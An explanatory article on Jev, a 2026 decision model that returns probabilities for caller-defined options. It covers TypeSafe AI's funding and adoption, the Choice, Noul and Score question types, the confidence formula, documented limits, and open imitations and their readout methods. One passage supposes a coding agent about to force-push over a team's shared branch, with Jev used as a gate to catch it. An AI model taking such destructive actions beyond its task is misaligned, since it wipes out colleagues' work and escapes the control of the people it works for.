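# Jev and decision models: AI that returns choices and probabilities instead of text

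## What Jev is and why engineers took notice

Jev is an AI model that the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A program sends it some text or data, a question and a list of allowed answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. It doesn't write text. On 12 October, the software consultancy Thoughtworks wrote in *Jev and the rise of decision models* (2026) that the model had been causing "a considerable stir in software engineering circles". Older tools could already do much of what Jev does. Much of the stir came from how easily an ordinary program can use the result.

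*刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, uses the example of a customer who tells a support desk that they have not been able to reach a payment service for several days and that their business is suffering. The support desk has to decide whether the message belongs with the technical team or with billing, how annoyed the customer is, and whether the matter is urgent. A program can send Jev the message and all three questions together. The reply might give a probability of 0.93 to "technical", 0.07 to "billing", and 0.97 to the matter being urgent. A few lines of ordinary code can then page the engineer on duty if the urgency figure is above 0.9, or put the message in the technical queue if it is not.

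### Why programs have trouble with prose

ChatGPT and most other well-known AI products run on large language models (LLMs), which have learned from enormous amounts of text and answer by generating more text. LLMs read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. An LLM produces its reply one token at a time (Rao, 2026, *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*), and the reply often includes the reasoning that led to the conclusion.

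Text output suits a person at a keyboard much better than it suits a program. If asked whether a support ticket is urgent, an LLM may reply "Yes", or "This looks high priority, since the customer is losing sales", or with a paragraph that weighs both possibilities and asks for an account number. A person can act on any of these replies, but code that checks whether the answer equals "yes" fails on the last two. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, writes that the application has to condense the LLM's prose into a standard format before using it. Jev removes that step, and Deutscher argues that eliminating the code for it saves developers time and removes a source of errors.

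Before Jev, engineers could already instruct an LLM to answer in a set format or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first wave of research on Jev, note that constrained decoding already guarantees output in the right format. Reliable formatting therefore cannot fully explain the excitement about Jev. Tang and Zheng point out that both methods still generate tokens one after another, often just to choose among a few known values.

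TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "can't" hallucinate, or confidently make things up. Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, explains that the caller fixes the possible answers before sending the request, so a model that must pick one of four options cannot invent a fifth. Restricting the form of the answer doesn't stop the model from picking the wrong option, though. It could still make mistakes that matter to a support desk, such as sending a ticket about a failed payment to the billing queue when the server is down.

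### A classifier that takes its categories on request

A classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. On a podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Almeida readily agreed that Jev is a classifier and added that people build classifiers in order to be useful, as 龙 reported in Chinese in *Jev创始人：“造产品、不造神”，追求“极致可靠性”，Jev将逆转“软件灭绝论*.

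Jev takes its categories from each request, whereas a conventional classifier learns a fixed set during training. To sort its tickets the conventional way, a company collects a few thousand old ones, has staff label them, and trains a model on the labels. If it opens a new department the next year, it needs new labels and another round of training. With Jev, the caller writes the categories in plain language and can change them from one request to the next. Tang and Zheng list small models that accepted labels at the moment of use years before Jev. Almeida thinks Jev may already do better than the narrow model that a professional machine-learning team would have built for a single task in 2019, though this is a founder's estimate, given on an investor's podcast.

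Kerner (2026), in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, begins with the rules databases use to keep rows above a threshold, match a keyword, or join two tables on a shared ID. These rules work when the data contains the answer in a clean form, but they fail on questions like whether two donor records describe the same person, or whether a job title belongs to sales or to engineering. Until now, Kerner writes, a data team had to train a model for each such task or pay for an LLM to write text that code then had to parse. Either is a lot of work for a small judgment repeated over millions of rows. Jev's answer can go straight into a column of the table.

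The column can also hold a number for how confident the model is, and much of TypeSafe's case depends on that number. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence turn out to be right. Almeida argues that if a model sorts a thousand tickets with 95% accuracy, but without any indication of which answers might be wrong, somebody has to check all thousand to find the fifty mistakes, which is the work the company wanted to save. In *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, 潘 cites TechCrunch for Almeida's comparison of such a model to someone who is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean for the rest, which he says is worth nothing for automation. If the mistakes are concentrated among the low-confidence answers, a person can check only those.

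The argument is sound, but it sets a condition for Jev without showing that Jev meets it. Even AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a friendly company profile, says that customers still need to check how accurate the decisions are on their own tasks.

### From ChatGPT to Jev

People listened to Almeida partly because of his time at OpenAI, where he worked on the research that taught language models to follow instructions and led to ChatGPT. The central technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Press accounts have exaggerated his role. 虎嗅网's article credits him with proposing RLHF, and 龙, in *速度快193倍、成本低444倍*, calls him a co-founder of ChatGPT. AI Engineer makes the more modest and more plausible claim that he helped develop the method.

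He came to think the method had sent the field in the wrong direction. He opens his launch post by asking why models that have been superhuman at chat for years have led to so little automation. In a talk that 龙 describes, he distinguished assistance, where a person checks what the AI does, from automation, where nobody is there. He argued that raters reward answers people like to read, so the models became very good at assistance. They still need a human in the loop, he said, because they were trained with one. His favourite example is OpenAI, which by his account has been trying to automate customer service since 2020 without success, despite every financial reason to do so.

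This diagnosis of LLMs in 2026 is only partly convincing. Laboratories now also train models on rewards that a computer can check without relying on human taste, such as whether a proof holds or a program passes its tests. Almeida lists this kind of training in the launch post's comparison table and concedes that LLMs do well where checking is easy and automatic. His argument is strongest for the many office decisions that have no test to run and whose answers go to another program, such as whether a customer is angry or a clause mentions a penalty. He proposes that for these decisions programmers treat Jev as a "smart if-statement", a branch in the code that depends on a judgment instead of an exact comparison.

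Almeida founded TypeSafe in 2024 with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. Gafni, an engineer who had built production AI systems, became chief technology officer, and Sheng, a former research engineer at Meta, became chief operating officer. That year the company joined a start-up programme run by Amazon's cloud business, which chose 80 participants from more than 4,700 applications and offered each up to $1 million in computing credits. Otherwise the company worked out of public view for two years.

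The launch post is dated 14 September 2026, but the press and the early research papers date the release to 15 September. On that day TypeSafe also announced a $40 million seed round, its first large investment, led by the venture firm DCVC. Jev began in early access with a waiting list. 龙 reported that by 21 September the company had dropped the list and was giving every new account $5 of credit, enough for about 120 million tokens. Demand had exceeded the company's expectations, and the service was briefly unable to respond normally.

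TypeSafe named the model after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. The name reflects the company's expectation that if a machine judgment costs almost nothing, programmers will put one in thousands of small places where nobody would have paid for an LLM.

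### "System One" or "decision model"

TypeSafe calls Jev a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into a fast, intuitive mode (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). Jev is like the fast mode because it answers at once, without first writing out a chain of reasoning. TypeSafe therefore advises developers to break a complicated task into several plain questions, ask them all together, and combine the answers with ordinary code.

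Simon Willison, a programmer whose weblog many developers read for news of new models, preferred the designer Maggie Appleton's term "decision model" to "System One". In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) reasoned that developers can see from Appleton's term that the model is useful for classification problems, such as detecting spam, suggesting labels and prioritizing a list. To understand "System One", a reader has to know some psychology and then guess what it implies for software. The plainer name has caught on outside the company. Thoughtworks, Kerner and Rao all use it in their headlines, and Tang and Zheng use a longer variant, "typed decision model", where "typed" means that the answer always has a form fixed in advance.

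People also disagree about whether Jev is an LLM. TypeSafe insists that it is not, whereas Willison describes it in a headline as a new shape of LLM. If an LLM is a model that answers by generating text, Jev is not one, because it generates none. Whether it is built like one is a separate question, and TypeSafe has not published the design. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) criticizes the company for releasing no technical description of the model, no downloadable copy and no scores on public benchmarks.

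### Measuring the stir

The earliest adoption figure comes from Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a gateway through which its customers can call AI models from many suppliers. Within 24 hours of launch, Constantin reported, Jev had reached 13% of Vercel's paid teams, the fastest adoption in the gateway's history. A team that sent one test request presumably counts as much as a team that rebuilt a product, so the figure reflects curiosity more than dependence. It is still a striking share for a company that hardly anybody had heard of the day before. Jev's low price and speed probably helped. TypeSafe charges about four cents per million tokens of input and nothing for output, and replies usually arrive in under half a second.

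Botmonster Tech, a small technology blog, reported that developers created more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev in five days on GitHub, where most programmers share their code. The blog is the only source for this count. Many such projects take only an evening to make, and some were jokes, a few of which Willison collected. One of them, Fatih Kadir Akın's jev-leftpad, reimplements left-pad, a famously tiny piece of code that adds spaces to the front of a word until it reaches a given length. Akın's version asks Jev to choose how many spaces are needed, from zero to ten. The task takes one subtraction, and TypeSafe states in its documentation that Jev cannot count or do arithmetic.

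Kyle Pena's jevchat builds a chatbot from Jev, even though Jev does not generate text. At each step, the program gives Jev the user's question and the reply so far, has it choose the next symbol, and adds that symbol to the reply. Willison calls the result terrible. It is still instructive, because an LLM writes in much the same way, repeatedly choosing a token from a fixed vocabulary. An LLM needs many passes to produce a paragraph. Jev is fast because it answers in a single pass, and jevchat loses that advantage by running Jev again for every symbol.

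Researchers responded almost as quickly. Tang and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv and found 28 papers that evaluated Jev or built something like it, all posted between 19 and 24 September, within nine days of Jev's release. The papers covered subjects including radiology reports, scam calls, crash records, contract clauses and video games. Every paper that names a version of Jev tested the same one, which limits the evidence, and Tang and Zheng call their review an early map of that evidence rather than a settled judgment. In the trade press, Voss (2026), in *Will TypeSafe's Jev Change How We Build AI Applications?*, described the AI community that week as "in uproar".

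Established companies followed in October. Databricks, Snowflake, MotherDuck and Astronomer, which all sell tools for storing or processing data, had each published support for decision models or a guide to using them by 19 October, when Kerner's article appeared. Thoughtworks had published its first piece on 6 October, before its general introduction. *How Jev can help improve the efficiency of RAG pipelines* (Penumarthi, 2026) covered systems that look up documents before an LLM answers. Competitors, including OpenAI, also appeared. *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* (Shao, 2026) described OpenAI, Almeida's former employer, as "hot on its heels" by 8 October.

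On 9 October 2026, TypeSafe AI announced in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, less than four weeks after its $40 million seed round. Andreessen Horowitz led the investment, Sequoia Capital and DCVC took part, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joined the board. The company put the figures in a footnote and called fundraising announcements boring in the main text.

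According to the same post, a third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, "are getting their Jev on", a figure that comes from TypeSafe itself. 潘 writes that the company also said outright that about a third of them had adopted the model, and Deutscher reports this as fact. TypeSafe has declined to name the customers, and neither wording makes clear whether a company counts once it uses Jev in a product or as soon as one employee opens an account.

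潘 summarises a Bloomberg report of 9 October that gave other figures from the company. Jev passed a million users within days, a count only TypeSafe can make. It handles trillions of tokens a day, and the business, with a little over twenty employees, makes a profit after operating costs. TypeSafe would not give its revenue, but its list price allows a rough guess, since a trillion tokens a day comes to about $15 million a year. If customers used five trillion a day and paid full price for all of it, revenue would be near $77 million, or about 1% of the valuation, which rests on what investors expect decision models to become.

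On 18 October, the programmer Parikh (2026) wrote in *To Make, or to Buy* that Jev had been the talk of the past few weeks but that things were cooling down a bit. Three weeks later, Rao still called decision models "hot right now", citing Jev and two newer products, one from Cloudflare and one from OpenAI.

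## What goes into a request and what comes back

Suppose a coding agent, an LLM that writes and runs programs by itself, is trying to fix a failing login test. It is about to run `git push --force origin main`, which replaces the team's shared copy of the code with the agent's own and can wipe out colleagues' work. The software around the agent can consult Jev before allowing the command. *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that benchmarks Jev against LLMs, reproduces a real request of this kind from 21 September.

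The request consists of a state and some questions. The state is the text or data that Jev has to judge, in this case the agent's task, the command, and the name of the branch the agent is working on. The four questions and Jev's replies were:

| Question | Type | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should the software run the command, ask a person, or block it? | Choice | ask 0.50, block 0.49 |
| Does the agent's task require the command? | Noul | yes 0.23 |
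| Could it overwrite other people's work? | Noul | yes 0.91 |
| Does it send data over the network? | Noul | yes 0.98 |

The reply took 0.42 seconds and cost two thousandths of a cent. It contains no reasons. It also doesn't stop the command, so the developer has to write code to do that.

*A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) includes a complete request in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. In the example, a company has filled in a form asking to sponsor a newsletter. Each question has a name chosen by the developer, a type, and an instruction in plain language. Choice and Score questions also have criteria, which describe each option or level. One option, `dev_tool`, has a description that mentions hosting and software for developers. The answers come back under the same names as the questions, so the code can look up each one by name.

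The state can be a single piece of text, a list of texts, or a set of named fields. According to aDeM0Ri's *Jev*, a Spanish-language guide, it can also include images as of version 1.14, which TypeSafe released on 14 October. That version added a fourth question type, Box, which locates something in an image, such as a field on a photographed invoice. Most of the published research used version 1.13, which had only the three original types.

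### Choice, Noul and Score

A Choice question gives Jev a list of options from which to pick one. Jev returns a probability for every option. The probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the options fits, so Jevals advises developers to include an "other" option.

An "other" option may not help much. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had Jev sort 37,709 incidents from a terrorism database into nine types of attack, one of which was "Unknown". Human coders had put 4,328 incidents in that category, and Jev identified almost none of them, even when given the database's own definitions. The LLMs in the comparison did little better. Models that other researchers had trained for the task identified between 39% and 55%. A developer who relies on an "other" option should therefore test it with cases that belong there.

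A Noul question asks whether something is true. Jev returns the probability of "yes", so the 0.23 in the table means that Jev gave "no" a probability of 0.77. The name is short for Bernoulli, as Almeida confirmed on the forum Hacker News. A Bernoulli distribution describes an event with two possible outcomes, such as a coin toss.

A Score question asks Jev to rate the state on an ordered scale of two to ten levels, numbered from zero. The developer describes each level in words. Jev returns a probability for each level, along with the expected level, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities.

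Parikh published an example that uses a short, enthusiastic restaurant review about curly fries. He asked how enthusiastic the reviewer was, with the levels Lukewarm (0), Happy (1) and Thrilled (2). Jev gave them probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.49. The expected level should then be:

(0 × 0) + (1 × 0.51) + (2 × 0.49) = 1.49

The displayed probabilities of 0, 0.51 and 0.49 give an expected level of 1.49, but Jev returned 1.48. Rounding could explain the difference, because Jev shows probabilities to two decimal places. For instance, underlying probabilities of 0.004, 0.510 and 0.486 would appear as 0, 0.51 and 0.49 but give an expected level of 1.482. Denney and DiGiuseppe checked 6,432 Scores this way and could reproduce 99.8% of them after allowing for rounding.

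The expected level is useful for sorting, but it can mislead when a program has to act on a single case. If Jev had given 0.51 to Lukewarm and 0.49 to Thrilled, the score would have been 0.98, almost exactly "Happy", even though Jev would have given that level no probability. TypeSafe warns developers not to treat the score as an exact position between two levels.

### How Jev calculates confidence

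Jev also returns a figure called confidence, between 0 and 1, with each Choice and Score. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists no such figure for a Noul. The company had not published the formula when the researchers behind *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the model in September, but by 4 October it was in the documentation. For a Choice with n options, where p is the probability of the most likely one, it is:

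confidence = (n × p − 1) / (n − 1)

An even split between the options gives a confidence of 0, and certainty gives 1. In between, confidence also depends on the number of options. A top probability of 0.75 gives a confidence of 0.5 with two options and 0.72 with ten.

When a question has two options, a confidence of 0.5 means that Jev gave its answer a probability of 0.75. If Jev is well calibrated, about three in four such answers should be correct, not half. The top probability is therefore better than the confidence for judging how likely an answer is to be right. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that the confidence on their Choice questions was almost exactly a rescaled version of the top probability, and they did not analyse confidence separately.

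The formula also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) points out that probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For the coding agent's command, a top probability of 0.50 among three options gives a confidence of only 0.25, which seems to call for a stronger model. But asking a person and blocking the command together had 0.99 of the probability, so there was hardly any doubt that the agent should not go ahead alone. A developer can catch such cases by adding up the probabilities of all the options that lead to the same action.

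For a Score, the confidence calculation uses the average distance of the probability from the most probable level. It divides this by the average distance from the middle of the scale if all levels were equally likely, then subtracts the result from 1. In the restaurant example, the most probable level is 1 and 0.49 of the probability lies one level away, so the average distance is 0.49. For an even spread over three levels, the average distance is 0.667. The confidence is therefore 1 − 0.49/0.667, or about 0.27, which is the figure Jev returned. If the 0.49 had been two levels away, the result would have been negative, and Jev reports negative results as 0.

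Other decision models calculate "confidence" differently. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that four smaller models derive it from entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. Probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.63 by that method and 0.84 by Jev's. A program that acts only on answers with a confidence above 0.8 would accept this answer from Jev and reject it from the other models, so developers who switch models need to choose new thresholds.

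TypeSafe may once have used entropy too. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces an example from the company's quick-start page with probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 and a confidence of 0.596. The documented formula would give 0.76, while entropy gives 0.594, a difference that rounding could explain. The example is probably left over from an earlier version, since the replies that Denney and DiGiuseppe collected from 19 September onwards already fit the documented formula. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the same formula for version 1.14.

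### Several questions about one state

According to TypeSafe, Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel, so that no answer can influence another. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested this by asking 150 pairs of questions both together and one at a time. The probabilities differed by 0.0085 on average. They differed by 0.0120 when the researchers repeated a request, typically 47 minutes later. Any effect of asking questions together is therefore too small to distinguish from Jev's ordinary variation.

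A developer can add or remove a question without affecting the others, which suits TypeSafe's advice to split up complicated tasks. For a start-up's pitch, TypeSafe suggests separate questions about market size, technical feasibility, and how the product differs from its rivals. If an investor later decides that the market matters more, the developer changes one number in the formula that combines the answers.

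Isolation can also make Jev's answers inconsistent with each other. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on which of 28 emotions a text expressed, with a separate Noul for each. People who label such texts usually pick one or two. Jev cannot take that into account because it judges each emotion separately, and it answered "yes" too often. Two open LLMs in the same test had the same problem. If the answers have to be consistent, the developer's code has to make them so.

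### What the documentation rules out

A Choice can have at most 255 options. Tang and Zheng report that, for longer lists, TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure that first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. One of the company's published recipes does something similar with a catalogue of 182 skills that an agent might need. It ranks them all in the first request, then compares the top three more closely in the second and can reject all three. None of the 28 papers in Tang and Zheng's review tested the two-stage procedure. One risk is that the right option scores badly in the first stage and never reaches the second.

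A request can contain up to 64,000 tokens, and the state plus the longest question can take up to 32,000 of them. aDeM0Ri notes that developers can raise the limit with a setting that has "Danger-Zone" in its name, but that TypeSafe warns this can make answers slower and less accurate. Developers cannot train Jev on their own data, so they can only change what they put in the state and how they word the questions.

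Jev cannot count, do arithmetic or compare dates, according to the documentation that Botmonster Tech cites. Ordinary code can do all three, so this limitation is less serious than it sounds, provided the developer notices when a question depends on them. For example, answering "Did the customer ask for the refund in time?" requires subtracting one date from another, which is easy to miss because the question contains no numbers. The code should calculate the number of days and leave Jev to judge whether the customer is asking for a refund.

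Denney and DiGiuseppe mention several other weaknesses from TypeSafe's list of nine. Jev takes questions literally. It is less reliable with double negatives and with questions that require it to connect several facts. It also loses accuracy when the state is full of irrelevant text, and it leans towards the first option in a Choice.

### Valid answers can still be wrong

In the launch post, Almeida writes that it is mathematically impossible for Jev to make a type error, and that a single counterexample would prove him wrong. A type error occurs when a program receives the wrong kind of value, such as a sentence where it expected a number. He is very likely right, because the caller supplies the labels and Jev only attaches numbers to them.

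An LLM without constrained decoding offers no such guarantee. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available LLM, to label the sentiment of 945 tweets without showing it any examples, it replied to 941 of them in prose.

Almeida's other claim, that Jev can't hallucinate, is true only in the sense that Jev can't invent an option. It can still choose a wrong one. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it a well-known test of reasoning about probability, which involves choosing the more likely of two statements. The first is that a person has a certain job, and the second is that the same person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The first must be at least as likely, because everyone who fits the second also fits the first. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times, but when the researchers changed the details, it chose the wrong statement all 500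 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

All 500 of those wrong answers were in the correct format, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them. People usually complain about hallucination when a model states something false very confidently, as Jev did here.

### Rounding and repeated requests

All the probabilities that Denney and DiGiuseppe received were multiples of 0.01. About 15% of those for Choice and Score questions were exactly zero, presumably because values below 0.005 were rounded to zero. Tang and Zheng cite a study that found no zeros in 2.4 million answers. The two findings may concern different question types, but Parikh's restaurant review confirms that zeros occur in Scores.

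The rounding matters most for rare events. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.00001 both appear as zero, although in a million records the first outcome would occur about 4,000 times and the second about ten. Rounding can also mislead developers who multiply probabilities from several questions, since a single displayed zero makes the whole product zero.

Jev's answers vary slightly when a developer sends the same request twice. Tang and Zheng report that in one study 4 of 510 labels changed when the same requests were sent again. In another, with 300 questions, at most 1.33% of decisions changed between two runs. When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated 1,000 comparisons between two texts, Jev made the same choice 98% of the time but returned exactly the same probabilities only 41% of the time.

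Many LLM services have settings that reduce this kind of variation, but Jev has none, and TypeSafe doesn't promise identical results. The changes are too small to matter for most uses, but they can move a borderline case across a threshold. A ticket with a probability of about 0.90 can go to the engineer on duty in one run and into the ordinary queue in the next. A company that may have to account for a decision later should store the original reply, because asking again might produce a different one. It should also specify a fixed version, such as `jev-1.13.0`, in its requests. With `jev-latest`, TypeSafe chooses the version, and a threshold that worked well on one version may not suit the next.

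## How a model can choose among options without writing text

TypeSafe has published instructions for calling Jev but no explanation of how the model arrives at its probabilities. In the launch post, Almeida lists a new model architecture, the training method RLCD and a "parallel sampler", which he says produces all of Jev's outputs in a single query instead of one token at a time. The company describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". It has not released the training data or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Tang and Zheng conclude that the public evidence can neither confirm nor refute TypeSafe's claims about the design.

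Other researchers disagree about Jev's design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes Jev as an encoder, a kind of network that analyses text without generating any, and attributes this description to TypeSafe. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) instead describes it as a pretrained language model with a classification head, a small extra layer that scores categories. Both descriptions remain unconfirmed, since *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) still listed the architecture as unpublished in November.

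Many developers have built imitations of Jev, though, and many of them have explained how theirs work. Rastogi mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 imitations. These show how a model can give Jev's kind of answer, even if Jev may work differently.

### Keeping only the scores for the options

Tang and Zheng could document how eight open models produce their probabilities. Six of the eight use an existing LLM as their backbone, the pretrained model on which the developers build. A step called the readout makes the LLM a decision model by turning its internal numbers into probabilities for the allowed answers.

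The simplest readout leaves the LLM unchanged. Geuter and colleagues put the state, the question and the options in an ordinary prompt, label each option with a letter, and tell the model to answer with one letter. For a ticket from a customer who can't reach a payment service, A might stand for the technical team, B for billing and C for sales.

The LLM processes the whole prompt once, which is called a forward pass. This produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that the token is more likely to come next. A chatbot would pick a token, add it to the text and run the model again. Here the program looks up only the scores for A, B and C, then stops.

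The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. If there are K options with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of option k is:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. This makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the total is 11.21 and the calculation looks like this:

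| Option | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| B: billing | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C: sales | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The program calculates probabilities only for the options it is given, so any model with this readout can avoid type errors entirely, as Jev promises to do.

The softmax also hides how likely the LLM was to choose any of the options at all. Suppose the LLM would almost certainly have begun its reply with "Sorry", and gave the letters A, B and C probabilities of only 0.0066, 0.0024 and 0.0010. After the program discards everything else, the result is again 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the answer mass, the total probability that the LLM gave to the option labels before the program discarded the rest. The check exposed a fault with gpt-oss, an open model from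 OpenAI, whose prompt format requires another marker before the answer. The answer mass was 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible, so a developer who saw only the final probabilities would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Letters are convenient because each is a single token. If the program compared the options' own names instead, an option with a long or unusual name could lose only because its spelling was less likely. But there are too few letters to label a long list of options. Geuter and colleagues' readout handles 16 options, while Jev accepts 255.

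*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) gets around the limit by using numbers in square brackets. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the model chooses option 12 by continuing with "12]". Without the closing bracket, the "1" of option 1 would also be the beginning of option 12. The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each continuation, then scales the results to add up to 1. Because all the continuations are known in advance, the program can score them side by side, so even a question with 151 options takes one pass over the prompt and at most three short extra steps. Geuter and colleagues compared this method with letters on the same LLM and found little difference in quality. They kept the letters because they need only one pass.

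### Scoring options with an encoder

Two of the open models use encoders. Most LLMs process each token using only the text before it, because they write from left to right. An encoder doesn't write, so it can use the text on both sides of each token.

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the readouts of both models, Laya and Open-Jev. The input contains the state, the question and every option. Each option is written as a name followed by its definition, such as "billing: payments, invoices and refunds" in the support example. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.

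Laya places a special marker token at each option and calculates the option's score from the numbers at that marker. Open-Jev calculates the score from the average of the numbers for all the tokens in the option's name and definition. Both then apply a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The numbers at Laya's marker can still reflect the definition, because they depend on the surrounding text, but averaging makes every word of the definition contribute directly to the score. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be one reason an option's name affects Open-Jev less than it affects Laya.

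Rastogi tested whether a small LLM, Qwen3-0.6B, would make better decisions if each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.0 percentage points on the kinds of task the model had trained on. Geuter and colleagues made the same change to three of their four models, and all three performed better than before training. This shows that a model can adapt to the change with suitable training, but not that the change itself helped, because their recipe changed several other things at the same time.

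### Processing the state once

A developer may want to ask twenty questions about one long contract. If the program sends a separate prompt for each question, the model has to process the contract twenty times. This is easy to avoid with an ordinary LLM, because its calculations for each token depend only on that token and the text before it. The results for the contract are therefore the same whatever question follows, so the program can store them and reuse them for every question.

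Visual Jev, an open model by Guanxu Yu and Yuhang Yao that answers questions about images, works this way. According to Tang and Zheng, when given 32 questions about one image, it was 8.9 times faster per question than when it handled them one after another. Some of the gain came from processing the questions simultaneously. It was 3.4 times faster than a system that also did that but reprocessed the image for each question. However, its peak memory use was higher, and a single question took longer than before. *FastJEV* (2026) reports a much smaller speedup, 1.05 to 1.26 times, from sharing the context across candidate answers and skipping part of the calculation.

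Cloudflare's model Clef instead puts the state, all the questions and all their options into one prompt. In Rastogi's tests, a joint prompt was practically as accurate as a separate prompt for each question, and the model ran 1.6 times faster. But earlier questions in a joint prompt can affect the answers to later ones, which TypeSafe's documentation rules out for Jev. Storing the state and attaching each question to it separately prevents this.

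Jev may do something similar. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which asking 17 questions about a contract took a median of 1.22 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for one question. One would expect such similar times if Jev processes the state once, but the researchers who ran the study caution that network delays and other overhead could also explain them. Rastogi notes that TypeSafe has not documented whether the questions share a forward pass.

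### Older methods for the same job

Researchers have used pretrained language models for classification since at least 2018, when the first GPT came out. For each new task, they added an output layer with fixed categories to the model. Other researchers soon found ways to supply the categories in words.

In 2019, Yin and colleagues classified text with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. To find the subject of a support ticket, such a model checks whether the ticket implies "This text is about billing", then repeats the check for every other label. But some answers, such as "none of the above", only make sense in comparison with the rest. Li and Wagle report that an open decision model that scores its options separately got 76.2% on the public questions of JevBench, a community benchmark for decision models. Their own method, which shows the same backbone all the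 options together, got 81.4%.

OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, made it common to choose an answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave each candidate text, without training it for the task. Around the same time, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze turned classification into a fill-in-the-blank (cloze) exercise. The program adds a sentence such as "This is a ___ problem" to the ticket and compares the probabilities of "technical" and "billing" in the gap. This is very close to the letter readout, except that the researcher must first choose a suitable word for each category.

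Search engines have used a yes-or-no version of this method in rerankers, which sort the documents a search has found by relevance. monoT5, a reranker from 2020, compares the scores of the tokens "true" and "false" for each document, much as a Noul could. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a set format, is a related method. Tang and Zheng point out that a choice from a list is the simplest such format. A decision model differs from constrained decoding mainly in that it returns the probabilities of all the options instead of generating one of them.

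For Tang and Zheng, the novelty lies mostly in the packaging, since they found precedents for most of the individual parts.

### Does a special readout make better decisions?

TypeSafe could still be right that a model built for decisions chooses better than an LLM with a few lines of code attached. A fair test would compare two systems that have the same backbone and training and differ only in the readout. Few researchers ran such a test at first. Of the 27 early papers that evaluated a model, Tang and Zheng found that 21 included no comparison with an ordinary model's label probabilities, and one was unclear. TypeSafe's comparison tool prompts LLMs to state their probabilities in words or figures instead of reading their token scores.

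In Visual Jev, Yu and Yao compared a readout designed for decisions with the LLM's ordinary token scores. Both reached an average accuracy of 0.761, and they dropped the special readout. A version with a fixed number of slots, trained on questions with at most four options, did much worse on questions with eight.

Ren and colleagues found a possible advantage for decision readouts in a test on scam calls. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen scam gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine call. A model trained through a decision readout scored 0.972. The same backbone, trained to generate its answer as text, scored 0.950 when they read the probabilities of its answer tokens. A combination of three decision models scored 0.974, but its lead over the 0.950 model was not statistically significant. Tang and Zheng give no significance test for the fairer comparison between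 0.972 and 0.950. Those two models were also trained towards different goals, so any real advantage might come from the training rather than the readout.

*From Text Decisions to Pixels* (Zhou, Yang and Zhao, 2026) most cleanly isolates the effect of how a model's answer is read, because it compares two methods on the same weights. The model either generated its answer as text or gave its choice through the scores for the option letters. The two methods made identical decisions on 3,669 photographs of pets. On 2,017 illustrated science questions, the version with extra training on image recognition answered 78.93% correctly by generating text and 80.81% through the scores.

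The two methods agreed whenever the generated answer was valid. The whole difference came from 55 invalid replies, mostly letters that did not match any option. The scores gave the right answer in 38 of those cases, or 1.88% of the 2,017 total.

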